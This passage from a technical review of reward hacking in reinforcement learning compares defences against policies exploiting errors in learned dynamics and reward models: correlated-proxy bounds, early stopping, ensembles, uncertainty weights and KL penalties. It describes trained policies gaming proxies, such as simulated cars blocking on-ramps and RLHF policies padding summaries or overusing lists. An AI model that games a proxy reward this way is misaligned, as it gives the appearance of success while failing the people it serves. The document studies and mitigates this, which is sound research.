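Suppose one policy's true return is higher than another's by more than ε, but the model predicts that it is lower by more than ε. The model's errors about the two returns must then add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most *B*, so this cannot happen if *B* is no larger than ε. Solving *B* = ε for *h* gives the formula. The robot with the swapped gaits is exactly at the limit, since its two returns, 11 and 10, differ by 1.

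The largest possible inversion grows quickly with the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Largest inversion, δ = 0.01 | Largest inversion, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.7 | 9.0 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, which is common in practice, returns lie between 0 and 100, so an inversion of 49.7 is about half the range. Keeping the tolerance at 1 would require a model error of about 0.0001. A simpler rule in the paper, slightly stricter than necessary, is that the effective horizon should be below √(ε/δ), which is 10 in the worked example.

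With γ = 0.99, MBPO's effective horizon is 100 even if it uses one-step rollouts, because the critic passes errors back from state to state. The formula is hard to apply to robots. If a deterministic model predicts a joint angle of 0.500 and the true angle is 0.501, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only 2. An ensemble's disagreement can't supply δ either, because it doesn't reflect errors that all the members share.

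### What this means for weighting

The inevitability theorem shows that an inversion exists, but it may be tiny, like the 0.02 in the gradient example, and training may never come near the two policies involved. A model can also misorder many mediocre policies and still identify the best one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward function doesn't guarantee hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) likewise distinguishes the largest error possible within a set of policies from the error a particular optimiser finds.

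Confidence weights can act only on that second quantity. They don't change the dynamics model or its ranking of policies, so every inversion remains after weighting. Any reduction in exploitation must come from changing the direction training takes or how far it gets. Two benefits of weighting in the two-action example, the delay and the effect of parameter sharing, work this way. The greater influence of real data also improves the proxy somewhat, because the critic then learns from a blend of model and environment. The blend is still an imperfect proxy, though better than the model alone.

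A reward penalty replaces the proxy, but the theorem applies to the penalised version too. The penalty helps because, if MOPO's assumption about the uncertainty measure holds, the remaining errors can only make policies look worse than they are.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the definition by Skalse and colleagues too strict, because almost every realistic proxy reverses the order of some two policies. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation *r* over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

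In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When they optimised the proxy, self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved fast while other cars waited indefinitely.

Their main theorem limits the harm by how far the new policy π strays from the base policy π₀:

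$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here *J* and *J̃* are the average true and proxy rewards, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of those rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. It grows quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in some situation and the new policy spends half its time there, χ² is about 24.

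Suppose *r* = 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. With χ² = 1.5, the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.33 standard deviations. With χ² = 4, the true reward could fall by up to 0.25 standard deviations.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the divergence as a penalty and compared it with the more common penalty on changes in action probabilities. The table shows median true rewards over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

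| | Traffic | Pandemic response | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The insulin task shows why the states a policy visits matter more than its action probabilities. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic task, staying close to the base policy prevented hacking but gave up most of the possible improvement. The results for the best penalty strength are optimistic because the designer has to choose the strength without seeing the true reward.

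The theorem applies only to policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes visits. Outside those situations, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Their method trains the policy against the worst reward function that fits the assumed correlation. The resulting bound is slightly tighter, at 0.38 and −0.24 in the two cases above.

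For an agent learning offline, the policy that collected the data is a natural base policy. A penalty on distance from it discourages every departure, including those whose outcomes the dynamics models predict well. Weighting by disagreement allows new behaviour wherever the models agree, but it also lets the policy drift towards errors they share.

### Stopping before the return falls

Another option is to limit how far training goes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true return usually rises and then falls during training on a proxy reward. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training first moves the policy in the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches a face,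 it has to move along that face, which may lower the true return.

Suppose the true reward's direction is within 30° of the proxy's. A step at 50° to the proxy is then at most 80° from the true reward, so it still helps. A step at 70° could be 100° from the true reward and lower the true return. The safe rule is to stop once the steps are more than 60° from the proxy. In general, if θ is the largest possible angle between the two rewards, training should stop when

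$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\times\lVert \tilde R\rVert$$

where ‖*R̃*‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, after removing any part that no policy can affect.

In tests on small artificial environments, the true return fell late in training in only 19.3% of cases, which supports the point that an imperfect proxy often does no visible harm. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst possible true reward. It also needs a reliable upper limit on θ. If the limit is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

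ME-TRPO uses a similar rule in practice, ending policy training when the policy improves under too few of the ensemble's models. Confidence weights slow training on transitions where the models disagree, but they include no test for when to stop.

### Repairing the model

None of these defences makes the dynamics model more accurate. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the model with human judgements, without collecting new data from the environment. People can often see that a predicted event is impossible even if they could not demonstrate the task.

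The method shows a person two imagined rollouts and asks which is more realistic. It is important not to ask which is better. If the model lets an agent walk through a maze wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7, a person who judges success may prefer the impossible route. For each rollout, the algorithm adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its transitions, which gives a total ℓ. Training then adjusts the model so that the following probability matches the person's answers:

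$$P(\text{first more realistic})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_1-\ell_2)}}$$

With totals of −3 and −5, this is 0.88. If the person chooses the second rollout, training makes that rollout's transitions more likely under the model and the first rollout's transitions less likely.

RENEW uses ensemble disagreement to select queries. It starts more rollouts from states where the ensemble members disagree, trains on the answers to its queries, then measures disagreement again and repeats. Weighting steers training away from transitions with high disagreement, whereas RENEW focuses on them, much as an exploration bonus does in the real environment.

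Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes, using models already trained on 500 transitions per ensemble member. The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly after 1,600 comparisons, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before repair | Starting states chosen uniformly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
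| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 comparisons from uniformly chosen states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. But comparisons carry little information. A model learned from scratch needed about a million of them to match one learned from roughly 1,000 ordinary transitions.

In these experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics gave the answers, so they did not test the claim that people can supply answers with little effort. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement but did not test whether policies trained in the repaired models did better in the environment. A model that predicts 97% of transitions correctly can still have a hole in one wall, which is enough for a policy to exploit. If every ensemble member has learned the same hole, the members will disagree little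 about it, and RENEW is unlikely to query it.

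## The same method applied to learned reward models

Learning to predict text doesn't teach a language model which of two answers people would prefer, so developers often train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a learned reward model stands in for human judgement. Like a dynamics model, a reward model is accurate near its training data, but a policy can learn to exploit its errors.

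### From human preferences to a reward

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt. The reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability of each choice, by the same formula that RENEW uses to compare two rollouts. With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that people prefer the first response is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The policy is a language model that writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores these responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm is often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. A simpler alternative, best-of-*n* sampling,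 leaves the policy unchanged, draws *n* responses and returns the highest-scoring one.

The reward model takes the place of the dynamics model, and a scored response takes the place of an imagined transition. The next state doesn't have to be predicted, because it is the old text plus the word the policy just wrote. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves only the reward uncertain. The reward model typically scores a response once, at its end, so errors can't compound over a chain of predictions, although the single score can still be badly wrong.

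### True reward that rises and then falls

Measuring how far a policy exploits a reward model would normally take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

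The small models' scores kept rising, but the true reward rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the starting one. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the true reward closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

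If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-*n* sampling reaches its highest true reward, 1.0, at *d* = 2, which means choosing from about 150 responses. At *d* = 3, or about 22,000 responses, the true reward falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward declined more slowly. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

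Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which responses move outside the reward model's training data. Lucky errors alone, if they are independent and normally distributed, would slow the rise in true reward but never reverse it. An ensemble can detect errors outside the training data only if its members extrapolate differently, which they don't always do. The experiments also leave out any difference between what annotators choose and what people want.

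*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

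### Combining the scores of an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with ensembles of five reward models. The members learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random start of their output layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and a rule they called uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO). For *k* members with scores *Rᵢ* and mean *R̄*, UWO uses

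$$R_{\text{UWO}}=\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

UWO subtracts the variance of the scores, scaled by λ, from their mean. It is therefore a reward penalty like MOPO's and, despite its name, does not weight samples.

Suppose three members give one response scores of 0, 1 and 5, and all give another response 0.8. The first response has a mean of 2, a minimum of 0 and, with λ = 0.5, a UWO score of −0.33. The second response, on which the members agree, scores 0.8 under all three rules, so it ranks below the first by the mean but above it by the minimum and UWO.

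The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. Human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues also ran experiments in which they reversed 25% of the labels.

With reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-*n* sampling up to *n* = 12,500, ensembles raised the final true reward above that of the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually fell when responses were selected by the ensemble's mean reward, but not when they were selected by the minimum or UWO. With PPO, the minimum and UWO reduced the fall but did not prevent it on their own.

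The table shows how often policies trained with noisy labels beat those trained against a single reward model, as measured by the true reward. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Reward model size | Best-of-*n*, mean | Best-of-*n*, UWO | PPO, mean | PPO, UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-*n* sampling, most of the gain came from averaging, which cancels some of the members' individual errors. The penalty for disagreement mattered more under PPO, which moves the policy much further from where it started.

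Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during PPO training. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% under UWO. The unpenalised policy was moving towards responses on which the members disagreed more, as expected if it was exploiting their errors. Validation loss on held-out data did not predict overoptimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the single reward model with the highest loss did not lead to it, while some with lower losses did.

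Hahami and colleagues later derived all three rules from one formula. An imaginary adversary may shift probability towards the lower scores but pays a cost for doing so, which a constant β controls. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

For scores of 0, 1 and 5, this gives 0.11 with β = 0.1, 0.78 with β = 1 and 1.78 with β = 10. The result approaches the minimum score as β shrinks and the mean as β grows. UWO equals this result exactly if the scores follow a normal distribution and λ = 1/(2β). Otherwise UWO can be too pessimistic, as in the example above, where it gives −0.33, which is lower than any member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error of the estimate at about 71% with five members.

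### Errors that the ensemble shares

Coste and colleagues found that combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty could prevent overoptimisation. Experiments with human labels gave a less favourable result. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model as a reward model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

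All 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they often ranked responses differently. When two of the largest models each scored 16 Reddit summaries, they gave the same summary the highest score 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they didn't.

Models with the same pretraining also shared more errors. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models that differed only in fine-tuning gave the same summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning would therefore miss about half of the score inflation that different pretraining reveals.

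The next table shows how often the best-of-*n* response beat one from the starting policy. The results are for the largest models, with *n* = 64 for summaries and 32 for the assistant. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the comparisons.

| Reward used to choose | Reddit summaries | Helpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
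| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining helped more than penalizing disagreement, and averaging the reward models' scores worked best at this size. A separate language model judge that had not been trained on the preference data also rated the ensembles higher. But in the reinforcement learning experiments, its ratings showed more reward hacking than the first judge's did, so a judge trained on the same data as the reward models can miss their errors.

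Reinforcement learning exposed several errors that all members of the ensemble shared. Lists appeared in about 8% of the responses in the preference data but in roughly half of the assistant's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries, which were rewarded for factual accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against individual members mostly changed in the same ways.

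The preferred Reddit summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so every reward model could learn to associate length with quality. None of the data showed that this association fails for much longer summaries. As with friction in the simulated pushing task, disagreement between the models can't reveal something that is missing from all their data, so a confidence weight or a penalty would do little to lower the score of a needlessly long summary.

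The labels may explain why Coste and colleagues found fewer lasting problems. Reversing labels at random adds noise without favouring any style, whereas human raters can consistently prefer something, such as longer summaries, and every member then learns that preference. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result. As the ensemble grows, the policy trained against it approaches the best policy at a rate of 1/√*n* for *n* members if their errors average out, but if the members share a bias, it approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

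### Cheaper and more varied ensembles

Pretraining several large models is too expensive for most developers, so in many methods the ensemble members share most of a network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters and found less overoptimisation than with a single output. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles in which each member adds a small set of trainable parameters to one large model, and others that randomly switch off parts of the network. These methods save memory, but the ensemble members share pretraining, which was the main limit on diversity in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

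The opposite approach is to use unrelated models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems. The reward was the average judgement of four models from different families, including the model in training. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept increasing. Averaging can therefore fail even with varied models, but the experiment did not test a penalty or weight for disagreement. The trained model was also small by 2026 standards, as were the policies that Coste and colleagues trained, and larger ones might exploit different errors.

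### Weighting responses by their uncertainty

A confidence weight would reduce a response's influence on training without changing its score. In RLHF without a critic, this influence depends on the advantage, which in its simplest form is the response's score minus the policy's average score.

Suppose a policy chooses between response A, which every ensemble member scores at 0.8, and response B, which has scores of 0, 1 and 5 and is truly worth 0. The starting policy picks each half the time, and the training objective subtracts the KL divergence from this policy, multiplied by 1. If *w* is the weight on B's advantage, the probability *p* of choosing B settles where

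$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=1.2\,\big(w(1-p)+p\big)$$

The 1.2 is the difference between the mean scores, 2 and 0.8. Without weighting, *w* is 1 and the policy picks B 77% of the time. With WIMLE's weight of 0.316, it still picks B 73% of the time. Subtracting the standard deviation from B's score lowers that share to 28%. Without the KL penalty, the policy would eventually always choose B at any positive weight, just as the critic's value for action B converged to 2 in the earlier example.

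Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, proposed weights of this kind for GRPO, the algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Their method, UARM, uses a single reward model that predicts a range for each score, and it adjusts the width of the ranges on held-out data. A wider range implies a larger noise variance *nᵢ*². If *r̄* is the group's average score and *s*² is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance, the weighted advantage is

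$$\tilde A_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

In their example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A useful response scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the group of four responses averages 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one 1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 1 for the others, UARM changes these to −0.22 and 0.40. The padded response has much less influence, but training still discourages the useful one because the score of 20 counts fully in the average. Weighting the average in the same way would lower it to about 6.1 and make the useful response's advantage positive.

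Pan, Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only how well it predicts scores. On HelpSteer, a set of rated responses, the mean squared error was 0.387 for the half that UARM was most confident about, 0.433 for the half that an ensemble was most confident about, and 0.611 for a random half. They leave broader tests of policy training to future work and warn that UARM's ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the held-out data. The ranges also reflect variation in the ratings themselves, so, like WIMLE's σ, they don't separate ignorance from chance.

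Other methods apply weights at different points. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward according to both the reward model's uncertainty and the annotators' inconsistency. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) weights whole prompts instead of individual responses. This reduces variance, but it also biases the gradient and changes the training objective.

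### Weighting preference pairs

Confidence weights have a clearer purpose when they apply to the human labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If one pair has the wrong label, correctly labelled pairs about similar responses contradict it. Lowering the mislabelled pair's weight moves the policy towards the correct labels, just as low weights on imagined transitions give conflicting real data more influence.

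*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a network to choose these weights. On Reddit summaries with 20% or 30% of the labels reversed at random, the network tended to give the reversed pairs clearly different weights from the others. At 40% the two groups overlapped more, and on a set of assistant conversations they became hard to tell apart. This is understandable, since at 40% the wrong labels are almost as common as the right ones.

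The strength of a preference can also determine the weight. *GFRIEND* (2025) weights each pair by log(1 + exp(α|*g*⁺ − *g*⁻|)), where *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are the preference levels of the two responses. With α = 1, a pair with equal levels has a weight of 0.69, and a pair three levels apart has a weight of 3.05. *TUR-DPO* (2026) both multiplies each pair's loss by a weight and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from a reward term inside the loss.

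### Penalising distance from the starting policy

Most RLHF systems also use a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the one it started with. For a response *y* to prompt *x*, the reward becomes

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where *r*(*x*,*y*) is the reward model's score, π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting one. If training raises a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the logarithm is 4.6. The penalty is then 0.046 with β = 0.01 and 0.92 with β = 0.2. It is the same whether the response is a real improvement or exploits an error in the reward model, because the formula contains no information about where the reward model is wrong.

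In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given divergence, the true reward was about the same with the penalty as without it, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty therefore limited the loss of true reward but did not direct the policy towards better responses.

Coste and colleagues got better results by combining a KL penalty with an ensemble. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of β = 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and this noticeably lowered performance. When they used the ensemble's minimum reward or uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO), β = 0.01 was enough and did not clearly lower performance.

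Eisenstein and colleagues found that even their most varied ensembles needed the penalty when the reward models were small. The table shows the assistant's average reward, as measured by the larger reward model.

| Smallest reward models | Stronger penalty (0.05) | Weaker penalty (0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Different fine-tuning, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |

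The weaker penalty let the policy move further from its starting point, and its reward fell in all three cases. The fall was much smaller with different pretraining. With the largest reward models, the weaker penalty instead gave higher rewards. How far a policy can safely move therefore depends on how accurate and varied the reward models are, which a fixed limit on divergence doesn't take into account.

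### What transfers between the two settings

The mathematics of ensembles is the same whether the models predict rewards or next states, so the evidence on pretraining may also be useful for dynamics models. This applies especially to those built on a large pretrained video generator, because copies that differ only in fine-tuning could share many errors.

Disagreement is harder to define for reward models because adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. If one ensemble member gives two responses scores of 1 and 2 and another gives them 6 and 7, they agree completely about the preference, but the standard deviation of their scores for each response is large. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training the two scores in each pair to add up to roughly zero. Dynamics models don't have this problem because they predict quantities that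 can be observed in the environment.

The main benefits of confidence weights in MBPO-style training also have no close equivalent in ordinary RLHF. The reward model usually scores every response, so low weights can't shift influence to human-rated responses. A fixed reward model also gives the same response the same score every time, so its error is a bias rather than noise that weighting could reduce.

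Collecting new data does transfer to reward models. Just as an online agent tries its policy in the environment, developers can ask people to compare the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same whenever a new reward model replaces the old one. Splitting training into *k* equal stages then adds β*d* log *k* to the final true reward. With β = 0.1 and *d* = 10, four stages would add about 1.4. Their experiments did not test this estimate over repeated rounds, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead makes small updates to the reward model during training, using information from the policy itself.

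New labels correct only the errors that people notice. An annotator can easily see that a summary is too long, but may miss a false statement in a confident answer, and the next reward model would then learn to reward such statements. A robot's fall, by contrast, shows up in the recorded data whether or not anyone expected it.
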